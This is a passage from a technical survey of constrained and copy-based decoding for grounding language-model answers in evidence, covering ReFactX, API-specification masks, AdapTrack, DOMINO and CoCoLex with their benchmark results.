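| Contracts | 16.31 → 34.75 | 14.89 → 37.59 | 16.31 → 34.04 | 16.31 → 33.33 |
| Articles | 77.24 → 86.21 | 77.93 → 86.21 | 55.86 → 75.17 | 73.79 → 78.62 |
| Code | 80.35 → 96.51 | 71.18 → 84.72 | 89.52 → 97.38 | 89.08 → 95.20 |

CopyGen improved the score for every wording, by an average of 13 points across the nine new versions. But changing the wording sometimes had a larger effect. On articles, the model gave 31 fewer correct answers out of 145 with paraphrase B than with the original wording, while adding CopyGen to the original wording gained 13. Even with CopyGen, paraphrase B scored slightly lower than the original wording did without it.

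Rewording the prompt also raised the score on code. Paraphrase B added 9 points there, more than half of CopyGen's gain, without any training or change to the decoding. It was the best version for code but the worst for articles, so no version was best throughout. The researchers wrote these versions to test CopyGen's robustness, not to find the best prompt, so a deliberate search might find larger gains.

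These results cover only instructions, since neither the prompts in the appendix nor the reported experiments include in-context examples. Contracts would be the most interesting place to try such examples, because rewording the instructions hardly changed the scores there, while fine-tuning raised them greatly. A single solved case could show the model how to write a line break inside a JSON string.

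## Constraints built from a fact store or a technical specification

CopyGen and the systems before it work from documents that come with the question. A developer can also turn the evidence into a constraint in advance and reuse it for every question. The prompt doesn't need to include the evidence, because the mask steers the model towards what the evidence contains. ReFactX does this with a very large collection of facts, and a study of web services does it with technical specifications.

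### Wikidata as a prefix tree

Wikidata is a public database that stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object. In *ReFactX*, Pozzi, Palmonari and colleagues (2025) wrote more than 800 million of these facts as short texts and stored them in a prefix tree, the structure that ReClaim uses for sentences. The idea goes back at least to GENRE, a 2021 system that, according to *Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling* (2026), used such a tree to generate entity names.

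Pozzi and colleagues illustrate the tree with six facts:

```
<Slumdog Millionaire>
    <director>           <Danny Boyle>
    <genre>              <drama film>
    <publication date>   <2008-08-30>
<Danny Boyle>
    <date of birth>      <1956-10-20>
    <given name>         <Daniel>
    <occupation>         <film director>
```

The real tree branches at every token, so two names that start with the same token share a branch until they differ. If the question is when the director of *Slumdog Millionaire* was born, the lookup goes like this:

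1. The model writes a short plan in free text: find the director, then the date of birth.
2. It writes "Fact:", which switches the mask on.
3. It chooses the film as the subject and "director" as the relation. Only "Danny Boyle" follows in the tree, so the model has to write that name even if it didn't know it.
4. The fact is complete and the mask switches off. The model notes that it needs Boyle's date of birth and writes "Fact:" again.
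5. After Boyle's name, the model's first choice for the relation is "born". No stored relation for Boyle starts that way, so the model takes "date" instead and completes "date of birth". Only one date follows.
6. The mask switches off again, and the model answers 20 October 1956.

Without the mask, the same model gave Boyle's date of birth as 15 September 1960. In this system the mask also retrieves facts, since each fact becomes part of the model's input for its next step. Constrained Hybrid Decoding, by contrast, builds its suffix tree from passages already in the prompt.

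The program also counts the unused facts below each branch, because the models tended to repeat themselves. For example, the euro has 26 entries under "country", and two of them begin with S. Once the model has written Slovakia and Slovenia, the count for S falls to zero and the mask blocks that letter, leaving 24 countries.

### What the prompt has to teach

The prompt determines when the model looks something up, through instructions and two in-context examples. Under these instructions, the model should plan its reasoning, write "Fact:" whenever it needs evidence, base the answer on the facts it finds, and otherwise reply "I don't know". The mask switches on only when the model writes "Fact:", and then ensures that whatever follows is in the store.

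The final answer is free text, so the model could look up the right date and still give a different one. One instruction also allows the model, when asked whether an event happened, to assume that it didn't if it finds no proof. If the database has gaps, this can produce a false "no".

Pozzi and colleagues used two examples throughout because they expected a longer prompt to slow the system. They don't report results with more examples or with none, so it is unclear how much the examples contribute.

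### Accuracy with and without the store

The baseline used the same models and the same prompt but no mask. The models still wrote "Fact:" lines but filled them in from memory. The comparison therefore measures the value of the store and the mask together. A test that put the relevant facts in the prompt would have separated their effects, but the researchers didn't run one.

They drew 200 questions from each of three public sets: WebQSP; Mintaka, which mixes eight question types; and 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions mostly take several steps to answer. A fourth set had 278 questions from a European central bank about matters such as company ownership, and used a separate tree of about 10,000 facts. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly without and with the store.

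| Model | Mintaka | WebQSP | 2WikiMultiHopQA | Bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.0 → 56.0 | 80.5 → 63.5 | 56.5 → 81.0 | 18.3 → 42.8 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 80.0 → 55.5 | 73.0 → 65.5 | 45.0 → 92.5 | 29.9 → 42.8 |
| Phi-4 14B | 75.0 → 51.0 | 73.0 → 61.0 | 39.0 → 69.5 | 23.7 → 41.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 60.0 → 39.5 | 64.0 → 55.5 | 30.0 → 73.0 | 21.9 → 35.3 |

With the store, every model did better on the questions that the models had answered poorly without it, and worse on the two sets they had already answered well. The gains on 2WikiMultiHopQA were large partly because its questions derive from Wikipedia and Wikidata, so the store is likely to contain the facts needed to answer them. Llama 3.3 70B graded all the answers, including its own.

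Much of the loss on Mintaka came from unanswered questions. The paper's percentages convert to these numbers for Llama 3.3 70B:

| Question set | Store | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mintaka | No | 164 | 32 | 4 |
| Mintaka | Yes | 112 | 10 | 78 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | No | 113 | 71 | 16 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | Yes | 162 | 11 | 27 |
| Bank | No | 51 | 170 | 57 |
| Bank | Yes | 119 | 119 | 40 |

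On Mintaka, the model gave 52 fewer right answers and 22 fewer wrong ones with the store than without it, which is a poor result for general knowledge. But the 164 right answers it gave without the store came from memory, so they are of little use to someone who needs evidence for an answer. Using the store does not guarantee a right answer either. On the bank questions, half of the model's answers with the store were wrong, even though the mask allowed only genuine facts after "Fact:".

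### Lists, counts and facts stored in one direction

The models did worst when a question required many facts. On the bank questions, the two largest models got less than 10% of the counting questions right. To count a director's films, a model must list them all and recognize when the list is complete, and the mask doesn't help it do either.

The order in which the parts of each fact are stored also matters. The tree stores "director" under the film, so a model listing Danny Boyle's films has to generate the titles itself before they can be checked against the tree. For the bank's small collection, the researchers solved this by also storing each fact in reverse.

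A smaller tree may work better. Decoding on Graphs, an earlier system, builds its mask from at most 120 facts connected to the people and things in the question. Pozzi and colleagues quote its scores with Qwen2.5 7B as 84.2% on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 92.7% on WebQSP, compared with 73.0% and 55.5% for ReFactX with the same model. The two systems were tested on different samples and graded differently, but RetroLLM's quotations also improved when its mask covered only relevant documents. However, Decoding on Graphs needs a separate program to identify the people and things in the question, which ReFactX was designed to avoid.

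Hybrid-QA, which doesn't use a mask, has the best result on Mintaka, 95.9%. It chooses in-context examples to suit each question and lets GPT-4 use a search engine and query Wikidata directly. Because it also used a different model, extra tools and human graders, it is unclear how much the choice of examples contributed to the score.

### The price of 800 million facts

The tree takes up 95 GB, too much for the memory of most computers, so the researchers keep it in an ordinary database on disk. The tree stores token numbers instead of words, so a model with a different vocabulary needs a new one.

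Looking up facts is fast. A small Qwen model took 303.9 seconds to write 4,000 tokens with the mask and 300.1 seconds without it, an increase of 1.3%. The lookup added about one millisecond per token on a graphics card that took 75 milliseconds to generate each token. On hardware that took only ten milliseconds per token, the same lookup would add about 9%.

*GRAFT* (2026), which describes a search tool for scientific papers, likewise reports that tree lookups take negligible time compared with running the model. But according to *Vectorizing the Trie* (2026), simple implementations cause severe delays on the specialized chips that run large models, because the program must follow the tree branch by branch.

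### How an API specification becomes a mask

A web API lets a program use another company's service by sending it requests. Each request usually includes arguments and goes to an endpoint, which is a web address combined with a method such as GET (to fetch data) or POST (to send it). Companies list their endpoints and arguments in a specification, often in a standard format called OpenAPI. Language models often get these details wrong. *Benchmarking Web API Integration Code Generation* (Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues, 2025) tested several open models, and none solved more than 40% of the tasks.

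In their July 2026 study, Maninger and colleagues tried to reduce these errors with a mask, with retrieved documentation, and with both. In one task, the model has to write a JavaScript request that saves a project in the planning tool Asana as a template called "New Project Template".

For the mask, a program translates the specification into regular expressions, the same kind of pattern that can hold a word bank. They narrow the choices as the model writes:

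1. When the model starts a request, it can choose only a method that the API supports.
2. After the method, it can write only an address that accepts that method.
3. After the address, it can use only that endpoint's arguments, each of them once.
4. After an argument's name, it can write only a value of the right type, such as a number or a piece of text, or the name of a variable.
5. It can't close the list of arguments until all the required ones are there.

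The patterns cover only the machine-readable part of the specification. In Google Calendar's specification, for example, the limit of 250 entries per page of results appears in an ordinary sentence, so the program doesn't turn it into a rule.

### What retrieval adds to the prompt

The other remedy uses a search program to compare the task with every endpoint's documentation and put the five closest matches into the prompt. Each match includes the endpoint's address, a one-line description, and the arguments, with a type and short explanation for each. The right endpoint was among the five for 95.2% of tasks.

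These entries are evidence, not in-context examples, because they don't show a solved task. The study had no condition with solved examples. In every condition, the prompt told the model to include the arguments it needed and no others.

### Retrieval, mask, or both

The researchers tested 24 open models with 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, including the StarCoder, DeepSeek-Coder, Qwen2.5-Coder and Llama families. They used 395 synthetic tasks for four APIs and 28 tasks adapted from real code on GitHub. In one version of each task, the model wrote the whole request, and in the other, it received the right endpoint and added only the arguments.

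The table gives the average percentage of correct requests, calculated from the paper's results for the 23 models that worked with the mask.

| Test | Neither | Retrieval | Mask | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole request, synthetic | 9 | 14 | 28 | 37 |
| Arguments only, synthetic | 26 | 25 | 57 | 48 |
| Whole request, GitHub | 40 | 39 | 50 | 51 |
| Arguments only, GitHub | 53 | 56 | 63 | 62 |

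The mask alone did better than retrieval alone in all four tests. Adding retrieval to the mask clearly helped in only one test, and it made results worse when the model already had the endpoint. The paper reports an average gain of 209% for the mask on whole synthetic requests, but this is an average of each model's relative gain, so models that started near zero dominate it. StarCoder 1B, for example, rose from 3% to 19%, which counts as a gain of 477%.

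By design, the mask eliminated invented endpoints and arguments. When the model wrote the whole request, retrieval reduced the share with an invented endpoint from 22% to 4% on the synthetic tasks, but only from 21% to 18% on the GitHub tasks. When the model supplied only the arguments, retrieval reduced the share of synthetic requests with an invented argument from 39% to 15%.

### Finding the endpoint and filling in the arguments

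Retrieval and the mask corrected different errors. Among the 16 models that could write runnable synthetic requests without help, retrieval raised the share of requests with the right endpoint from 38% to 72%, while the mask raised it to 45%. But 20% of the requests with retrieval were fully correct, compared with 32% with the mask.

Retrieval lost most of its advantage because the models used too many of the arguments they had read about. Asana has an option that formats replies for human readers. Every endpoint accepts it, so it appeared in every retrieved entry, and the models often added it for no reason. For StarCoder2 15B, unnecessary arguments rose from 6% to 19% when the endpoint was given. These arguments were all valid, so a mask would not have blocked them.

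The instruction against unnecessary arguments didn't prevent this. However, the researchers chose open models that weren't trained to follow instructions, because such models are better at continuing unfinished code. Models with that training might use the documentation more selectively. GPT-4o, which has that training, improved with retrieval from 58% to 66% on whole synthetic requests. The best open model, DeepSeek-Coder 33B, reached 67% with both remedies.

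Neither remedy ensures that the argument values are right. With retrieval, Code Llama 13B found the right endpoint for 86% of the synthetic tasks, but its accuracy on the values of correctly named arguments fell from 78% to 60%. It got 28% of whole requests right with the mask alone and only 7% with both the mask and retrieval.

Part of the mask's benefit came from forcing models to write valid JavaScript, not from evidence. Without it, most of the Qwen2.5-Coder and Llama 3.1 models couldn't validly continue the unfinished code. On whole GitHub requests, these two families account for the entire average gain. The other 15 models averaged 56% without help, 55% with retrieval, 55% with the mask and 53% with both. Differences that small mean little with only 28 tasks, but they are a reason to doubt the researchers' advice to use a mask unconditionally.

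The mask also caused failures. Code Llama 70B wrote runnable code for all 395 synthetic tasks without the mask, but 75 of its attempts failed with it, mostly because the code was incomplete or crashed. Generation slowed from about 30 tokens per second to between 7 and 10. The researchers describe their program as an unoptimized prototype and point to faster designs that precompute much of the mask.

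### From API calls to prose

An API specification is a complete list of what is allowed, so a decoder can safely mask everything else. A mask this strict would block grounded paraphrases of a document, because a document doesn't contain every sentence it supports. ReFactX avoids this by applying the mask only to facts.

Correctness is also easier to define for a request, which either matches the expected one or doesn't, than for a prose answer, which can be right in many wordings. A mask that pushes the model away from its preferred wording could therefore do more harm in prose. Maninger and colleagues saw a mild form of this risk even in code, where some models may prefer to write requests in a way the mask doesn't allow.

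The mask for web requests also leaves argument values open, and these are the part of a request that most resembles a factual claim. It checks an argument's name and type, but the value, such as "New Project Template", comes from the user's task. A similar mask for the pump question could require a field called "replacement year" to contain a year, but it would accept 1998, 2001 or 2004.

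## What masking does to the model's choices

A mask can block every invalid answer and still lead the model to the wrong valid one, because masking works one token at a time and doesn't account for how likely the model is to finish a passage it has just begun.

### How a mask can favour the wrong passage

Suppose the question is why engineers replaced a pump, and the logbook contains two sentences: "The inspector arrived at noon. Corrosion had ruined it." A mask like ReClaim's makes the model copy one whole sentence. For simplicity, everything after the first word of each sentence counts as one token.

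The model's most probable answer is a paraphrase, "The pump had corroded", so it gives "The" a probability of 0.5 as the first word. After "The", it gives the rest of the paraphrase 0.98 and the rest of the inspector sentence 0.02. It gives "Corrosion" 0.1 as the first word and, after that, gives the rest of that sentence 0.9.

| Permitted answer | First word | Rest | Original probability | Share of the permitted total | Share with the mask |
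|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The inspector arrived at noon. | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 10% | 83% |
| Corrosion had ruined it. | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 90% | 17% |

At the first step, the mask allows only "The" and "Corrosion", and rescaling gives "The" a probability of 0.5/0.6, or 0.83. After "The", the mask allows only one continuation, so rescaling raises its probability from 0.02 to 1. This removes the model's only indication that the inspector sentence was a bad answer. Greedy decoding would always choose the inspector sentence.

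In general, for two permitted answers $a$ and $b$,

$$\frac{P_C(a)}{P_C(b)} = \frac{P(a)}{P(b)} \cdot \frac{Z(b)}{Z(a)},$$

where $Z(a)$ is the product, over the steps of $a$, of the probability that the mask leaves in place. Li and colleagues derive this in their work on AdapTrack. Here $Z$ is 0.6 × 0.02 = 0.012 for the inspector sentence and 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 for the corrosion sentence. The original odds were nine to one for corrosion, and the mask makes them five to one for the inspector. The odds stay as they were only when the two products are equal.

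The result changes if the model may end a quotation early, as in Constrained Hybrid Decoding. If the model gives the closing bracket a probability of 0.08 after "The" and 0.05 after "Corrosion", then with the mask it quotes just "[The]" 67% of the time, the whole inspector sentence 17% and the whole corrosion sentence 16%. Most of the wrong quotations become fragments, but the right one is no more likely. The mask switches off after the bracket, so the model can still finish with its paraphrase and write "[The] pump had corroded".

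Li and colleagues show the same effect with a real model and PyTorch, a programming library that had moved its function for finding the rank of a matrix from `matrix_rank` to `linalg.matrix_rank`. The model gave the old name a probability of 57%, the new name 19%, and an unrelated function, `matrix_power`, 0.2%. A mask that allowed only current names should have led to the new one. But some other current names begin with "matrix", as the old name does, so the mask allowed that beginning, and `matrix_power` ended up with 58%.

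Some quotations in RetroLLM began well but lost their relevance within 13 tokens, probably because of the same problem in documents. The problem may also help explain why Mistral-Nemo quoted the wrong passage more often with a mask than without one when the evidence included distractors.

### Why a mask on the answer can still help

Nguyen and colleagues proved that adding a mask never lowers the probability of a correct answer the mask allows. The example is consistent with this, since the probability of the corrosion sentence rises from 0.09 to 0.17. The probability of the inspector sentence rises much more, from 0.01 to 0.83. The proof does not cover whether a mask preserves the relative probabilities of the answers it allows.

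The proof also depends on several assumptions:

- The prompt, the required format and any reasoning before the answer are the same with and without the mask.
- The mask allows the correct answer.
- Only one exact string counts as correct.

The probability of the correct answer strictly rises if the mask also removes, somewhere along that answer, a token the model might have chosen.

The third assumption suits a number or a date better than a sentence. Without a mask, the model in the example gives the paraphrase a probability of 0.49 and the corrosion sentence 0.09, so at least 58% of its answers are grounded. With the mask, only 17% are grounded. The mask is an improvement if the user needs an exact quotation, because it raises the probability of the corrosion sentence from 0.09 to 0.17, but it is a serious loss if any grounded answer will do.

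### Does a fixed format harm reasoning?

The main dispute about masks concerns formats such as JSON. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found that models reasoned significantly worse when they had to answer in a fixed format, and that stricter formats generally did more harm. Kurt disputed the results in *Say What You Mean*, on behalf of .txt, a company that specializes in constrained decoding. According to Nguyen and colleagues, the company objected that the comparison between constrained and unconstrained answers was unfair.

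In *Thinking Before Constraining*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (January 2026) warned that constrained decoding can restrict reasoning. They proposed letting the model reason freely until it produces a trigger token, which switches the mask on. In a later paper, the same group shifted its emphasis, attributing the loss mostly to differences between prompts and formats.

The later paper reports tests of ten open models on school mathematics, competition mathematics and the last-letter puzzle. The models reasoned either inside JSON or in ordinary text first, and each version was run with and without a mask. The clearest evidence that reasoning inside JSON can lower accuracy even without a mask comes from a harder puzzle with eight names. With no mask in either case, the small model SmolLM3 solved 14.4% of the puzzles when it could reason in ordinary text first, but none when it had to reason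 inside JSON, although it wrote valid JSON 97.6% of the time.

With the mask on, reasoning inside JSON often lowered stronger models' scores only slightly. In school mathematics, Llama 3 8B scored 71.8% when it reasoned inside JSON and 77.8% when it reasoned freely first, while Qwen3-8B scored 90.9% and 91.4%.

In every matched comparison on school mathematics and the puzzles, the masked version scored at least as high as the unmasked one. But some of the gains are inflated. Gemma 2 9B went from 0% to 86.7% on school mathematics in JSON, probably because of strict grading. The grader rejected otherwise valid JSON wrapped in the markers that chatbots often put around code, even though a program could easily remove them.

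The puzzle results show separately how much it helps to enforce a correct format and to rule out impossible answers. When models reasoned freely first, a mask that enforced only valid JSON added at most 1.2 points for nine of the ten models. Requiring exactly four letters as well added another 1.0 to 17.4 points. In one case, the model had correctly listed the letters o, y, a and a but then wrote "oya", and the mask forced it to add the missing letter. Other corrections changed only the formatting, such as removing the spaces from "h e n e".

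Letting the model reason freely and then limiting its short answer to the dates in a logbook would be a similar constraint. But the puzzles and mathematics questions came without documents, so they don't show how much that limit would help.

### The mask and the examples on the same puzzle

Nguyen and colleagues also compare a mask with in-context examples on the same task, which is rare. Six Qwen models attempted the four-name puzzle with different numbers of examples, and a second model extracted each answer, with or without a mask. The table shows average accuracy, calculated from the paper's results.

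| In-context examples | Without a mask | With a mask |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 74% |
| One | 67% | 70% |
| Four | 73% | 76% |

The mask improved results in all 18 comparisons, by 2.0 to 6.4 points. The examples had much larger effects on some models, in both directions. Without a mask, four examples raised Qwen3-4B from 57.5% to 76.4%, but a single example lowered Qwen3.5-2B from 62.9% to 39.6%. A developer could add this mask without much risk, but would need to test the examples on the particular model.

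### Constraining the reasoning itself

According to Nguyen and colleagues, masking a model's reasoning can help or hurt, depending on what the mask removes. The model always fails if the mask excludes every line of reasoning that leads to the right answer, and always succeeds if the mask allows only good reasoning. A realistic mask falls between these cases, allowing some good and some bad reasoning.

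Forcing a model to begin with "Let's think step by step" is a very mild constraint. In tests on school mathematics, its effect ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 2.5. In competition mathematics, three of the four models gained between 1.1 and 2.4 points, but Qwen3.5-4B fell from 62.2% to 55.6%.

STOC-TOT's word list is one of these uncertain cases because it applies to the answers to sub-questions as well as the final answer. If the list blocks a word needed at an early step, every later step may be worse.

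### Tokens that cross a boundary

A badly built mask can worsen a model's output even when it allows the right text. Beurer-Kellner, Fischer and Vechev (2024), in *Guiding LLMs The Right Way*, trace one such problem to tokens that combine several symbols. In JSON, a model may normally write a space and a quotation mark as a single token. A mask that checks one symbol at a time blocks this token, even though the two symbols are allowed in that order. The model must then use a less natural sequence of tokens, which can change everything it writes afterwards.

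The paper that introduced DOMINO, a constrained decoding program, tested Mistral 7B on school mathematics problems answered in JSON, with five in-context examples. The model scored 41.5% without a mask and 30.8% with the simple mask. With a mask that looked only slightly further ahead, it scored 10.0%. With DOMINO, which checks whether the whole token fits, however many symbols it contains, it scored 41.8%.

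In another of their tests, which is closer to working with documents, the model had to list the names in a given sentence. Mistral scored 21% without a mask, 9.8% with a program that inserts fixed pieces of JSON, and 21% with DOMINO. The constraint applied to the JSON and didn't check that the names came from the sentence.

A mask built from evidence could have the same problem. Many tokenizers use different tokens for "1998" with and without a space before it. The logbook's "in 1998" contains the token with the space, but a model that has just opened a bracket may be more likely to generate the one without. A mask that compares tokens would block that token, but comparing characters instead would avoid this. DOMINO isn't designed for constraints that change with every question, because it prepares each constraint in advance, which took one to five seconds for most of the formats tested.

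DOMINO leaves an answer unchanged if it would have been valid without masking. But it doesn't correct the relative odds of the permitted answers, so it would still favour the inspector sentence.

### Masks that exclude correct answers

Some masks exclude correct answers by mistake. Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, tested a mask for TypeScript, a programming language in which every value has a type, such as number or text. The mask is meant to allow only programs whose types are consistent, but it doesn't support some features of the language.

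Programs written without the mask passed significantly more tests in 22 of 24 comparisons with six models. Qwen2.5 32B, for example, solved 82.3% of one set of problems without the mask and 72.3% with it. The mask would have rejected 982 of 4,231 valid programs that the smallest model wrote without it.

One of these programs calls a function named `isPalindrome` before defining it, which TypeScript permits but the mask doesn't. With the mask on, the model wrote "is" and then had to complete the name of an existing function. The only suitable one was `isNaN`, which checks whether a value is not a number. The finished program had consistent types but gave wrong results. As with "The" in the logbook, the mask allowed the start of the model's preferred answer and then blocked the rest.

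Biagiola and colleagues then used TOML, a simple format for settings files, to test the effect of small omissions from a mask. The complete mask allowed everything in the format, and a second mask differed only in banning the optional space before an equals sign. The table shows exact match in percent.

| Model | No mask | Complete mask | No space before "=" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 31.3 | 48.1 | 28.6 |
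| Qwen2.5 32B | 40.3 | 41.3 | 39.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next 80B | 62.5 | 62.5 | 1.9 |

The complete mask helped the smallest model a great deal and the largest not at all. Banning the space ruined the largest model's results, with 97% of its attempts exceeding the time or length limit. The model could have written the same settings without the space, but this was not its usual way of writing them, and it seldom found the alternative. Banning comments made almost no difference, so the harm depends on how often the model uses the banned feature.

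These results come from code and settings files, and a short quotation gives a model less opportunity to run on until it hits a limit. They still suggest that limiting a model to a word list is risky. STOC-TOT's word bank leaves out stop words, which seem as unimportant as a space before an equals sign but appear in almost every sentence a model writes.

### Going back to an earlier token

AdapTrack corrects the odds by letting the program return to an earlier choice. In the logbook example, it would work like this:

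1. The program applies the mask as usual, and the model probably starts with "The".
2. The program finds that the mask blocks 98% of what the model would write next. It therefore reduces its estimate for "The" from 0.5 to 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01. It hasn't yet explored "Corrosion", so that estimate stays at 0.1.
3. By these estimates, "The" should have a probability of 0.01/0.11, or 0.09, instead of 0.83. The program keeps it with a probability of 0.09/0.83, about 11%, and otherwise goes back and writes "Corrosion".
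4. It makes the same check after "Corrosion", where the mask blocks only 10%, so it rarely goes back again.

Over many runs, the model would quote the corrosion sentence 90% of the time, the share it had among the permitted answers before masking.

Li and colleagues evaluated AdapTrack on four programming tests. In two of them, the model had to complete a call to a TensorFlow function whose name got a longer prefix in a new version of the library. The other two, HumanEval and MBPP, are general programming tests, run with a mask for TypeScript. The table shows the percentage correct for Qwen2.5 Coder 7B.

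| Test | No mask | Mask | AdapTrack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renamed functions, synthetic | 7.2 | 18.4 | 54.9 |
| Renamed functions, code from GitHub | 21.7 | 35.6 | 49.3 |
| HumanEval | 65.4 | 64.2 | 69.2 |
| MBPP | 66.9 | 66.7 | 70.8 |

The synthetic test exaggerates the benefit, because the researchers designed it to lead models towards the old names. The gains on general programming are smaller and more typical. On MBPP, two of the other three models still did better without a mask than with AdapTrack. The researchers attribute this to the limitations of the TypeScript mask, and going back can't recover an answer that the mask forbids. This mask is based on the same earlier work as the one that rejected `isPalindrome`.

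In the synthetic test, AdapTrack needed 20% to 60% more runs of the language model than an ordinary mask. Going back at most eight tokens gave nearly all the benefit there, but function names are short. A quotation might run for a dozen tokens before it is clear that the passage is irrelevant, and the program would then have to go back further.

### Comparing several drafts

Another remedy is to write several drafts at once. At each step, a program weights each draft by the probability the model gave to the tokens the mask allowed, then copies drafts with high weights and drops those with low ones. The corrosion sentence gets a total weight of 0.54 and the inspector sentence 0.012. With enough drafts, this weighting exactly cancels the distortion. With only four, there is a 48% chance that all of them start with "The", which leaves no better draft to copy. With 16, the chance is 5%.

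In *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, Dang, Song and colleagues (2026) reduce the number of drafts needed by improving the choice of each token. They train a small statistical model to imitate the language model, and use it to estimate how likely each possible token is to lead to a permitted ending. In the logbook example, this should lower the probability of "The" before the language model has written anything.

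In a test of Llama 3.1 8B on writing database queries, accuracy with an ordinary mask rose from 59.8% with one draft to 67.2% with eight. With the improved method of choosing tokens, it rose from 56.2% to 69.1%. Most of the gain therefore came from having several drafts. The improved method added about two points at eight drafts but lowered accuracy by 3.6 points when there was only one. In a test on calling software functions with 16 drafts, the improved method scored 71.6% and the ordinary mask 69.7%.

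The method also accounts for the length limit, so the model can't start something it has no room to finish. With four drafts, about 5% of JSON function calls broke the rules under an ordinary mask, and none did under the new method. The same check could help a mask that requires whole sentences or clauses.

An ordinary mask made each token take 8% longer, but the improved method took 3 to 10 times as long as decoding without a mask. Dang and colleagues didn't test quotations from documents. In principle the method could handle them, because a finite-state machine can represent all the continuous passages of a text. But part of the work grows with the square of the number of transitions in that machine, so quoting from a long manual could take much more computation than generating a function call.

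## CoCoLex: favouring the evidence without forbidding other words

In the corrosion example, after the model wrote "The", the mask forced it to continue with the sentence about the inspector. With a soft constraint, the model could still have written "pump had corroded".

*CoCoLex* (Santosh, Elkhayat and colleagues, 2025) describes a soft constraint for answering legal questions, where a single sentence may need both a court's exact terms and the writer's own explanation. The name is short for "confidence-guided copy-based decoding for legal text generation".

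### Mixing two distributions

At every step, CoCoLex combines the model's ordinary probabilities with a second set that favours copying. It builds the second set as follows:

1. As the model reads the supplied passages, the program stores the model's internal state at each position, along with the token that comes next there.
2. When the model is about to write a token, the program measures the distance between the current internal state and each stored one.
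3. A position at distance $d$ gets a weight of $e^{-d}$, so similar positions count for much more than dissimilar ones.
4. The program keeps only the closest positions, adds up the weights for each next token $v$, and divides by the total:

$$p_{\text{copy}}(v) = \frac{\sum_{i:\ v \text{ follows } i} e^{-d_i}}{\sum_i e^{-d_i}}.$$

The final probability is a weighted average of the two,

$$p(v) = \lambda\,p_{\text{model}}(v) + (1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{copy}}(v).$$

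NEST uses the same kind of average but can also copy several tokens at once, which CoCoLex never does. This averaging goes back to pointer-generator networks, which See, Liu and Manning used to summarize news in 2017. Those networks learn when to copy during training, while CoCoLex needs no training. *When Copying Is Hard* points out that they were meant to improve the text, not to copy it character for character.

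Suppose the model has written "Engineers replaced it in". Two positions in the pump logbook have a similar context. The first comes after "replaced the pump in" and has a distance of 1.0 from the model's text, and its next token is 1998. The second comes after "inspected it in" and has a distance of 3.2, and its next token is 2004. Their weights are 0.37 and 0.04, which give copying probabilities of 0.90 for 1998 and 0.10 for 2004.

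| Next token | Model | Copying | Mixed, λ = 0.8 | Mixed, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 1998 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| 2004 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.125 |
| Everything else | 0.05 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.025 |

Greedy decoding, which the researchers used, now writes 1998. Copying also helps the model choose between the two dates in the logbook. But with λ at 0.8, sampling would still produce the invented date 40% of the time.

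The program has to add the two sets of probabilities. If it multiplied them, every token missing from the evidence would get a probability of zero, and the soft constraint would turn into a word-list constraint. Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Decoding*, do multiply, but they get their second set from the language model itself, which reads the documents without the question and gives every token some probability. Their formula is

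$$q(v) \propto p_{\text{full}}(v)^{1-\eta}\,p_{\text{documents}}(v)^{\eta},$$

where $\eta$ is larger when the two disagree and the search results look reliable. When Llama 3 8B wrote biographies, the share of accurate facts rose from 71.2% to 84.5%. Adding instead of multiplying gave 82.5%, so the second set of probabilities mattered more than the way of combining them. The method doubled the time per token.

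### How much the confidence rule does

CoCoLex sets the weight λ by the model's confidence,

$$\lambda = e^{-H/\log |V|}.$$

Here $|V|$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and $H$ is the entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over them. $H$ is zero when one token has all the probability and $\log |V|$ when all tokens are equally likely. The program also averages λ with its recent values and keeps it between 0.2 and 0.8.

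In practice, λ probably stays at 0.8 most of the time. With the tested models' vocabularies of about 32,000 tokens, λ falls below 0.8 only when the model is at least as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely tokens. In the pump example, the model is quite unsure of the date, yet the formula gives about 0.9, which the program cuts to 0.8. The lower limit never applies, because the formula can't give a value below 0.37.

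With a weight of 0.8 on the model's own probabilities, copying can overturn the model's first choice only if that choice leads by less than 0.25. If the model gave 2001 a probability of 0.70 and 1998 a probability of 0.20, the mixture would give them 0.56 and 0.34, and the model would still write 2001. Copying therefore has little effect when the model is confident, even if its confidence comes from memorised information that the document contradicts.

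### Results on five legal collections

The researchers tested Mistral 7B and Saul 7B, a relative of Mistral with further training on legal text. They used five collections:

- CUAD has 4,182 questions about contracts, with answers taken word for word from the contract.
- OALQA has 2,024 questions about Australian law.
- ObliQA has 2,786 questions about financial regulations in Abu Dhabi, again with extracted answers.
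- AQuAECHR has 1,116 questions about judgments of the European Court of Human Rights.
- CLERC has 1,000 US federal case documents, which the model continues with legal analysis and citations.

Answers in CUAD average 31 words, while those in the other datasets average 90 to 194. In every test, the researchers supplied the right documents, so a search program only had to pick passages from them.

The scores come from AlignScore, an automatic tool that estimates how well one text supports another. Faithfulness scores compare the answer with the supplied passages, and correctness scores compare it with a reference answer. Each entry gives the score out of 100 with ordinary decoding, then with CoCoLex.

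| Collection | Faithfulness, Mistral | Faithfulness, Saul | Correctness, Mistral | Correctness, Saul |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUAD | 76.3 → 81.0 | 73.2 → 84.8 | 68.2 → 71.1 | 38.7 → 49.6 |
| OALQA | 59.9 → 60.9 | 52.8 → 59.2 | 41.4 → 49.8 | 32.3 → 52.7 |
| ObliQA | 90.8 → 96.0 | 83.1 → 91.1 | 73.4 → 86.0 | 62.5 → 83.4 |
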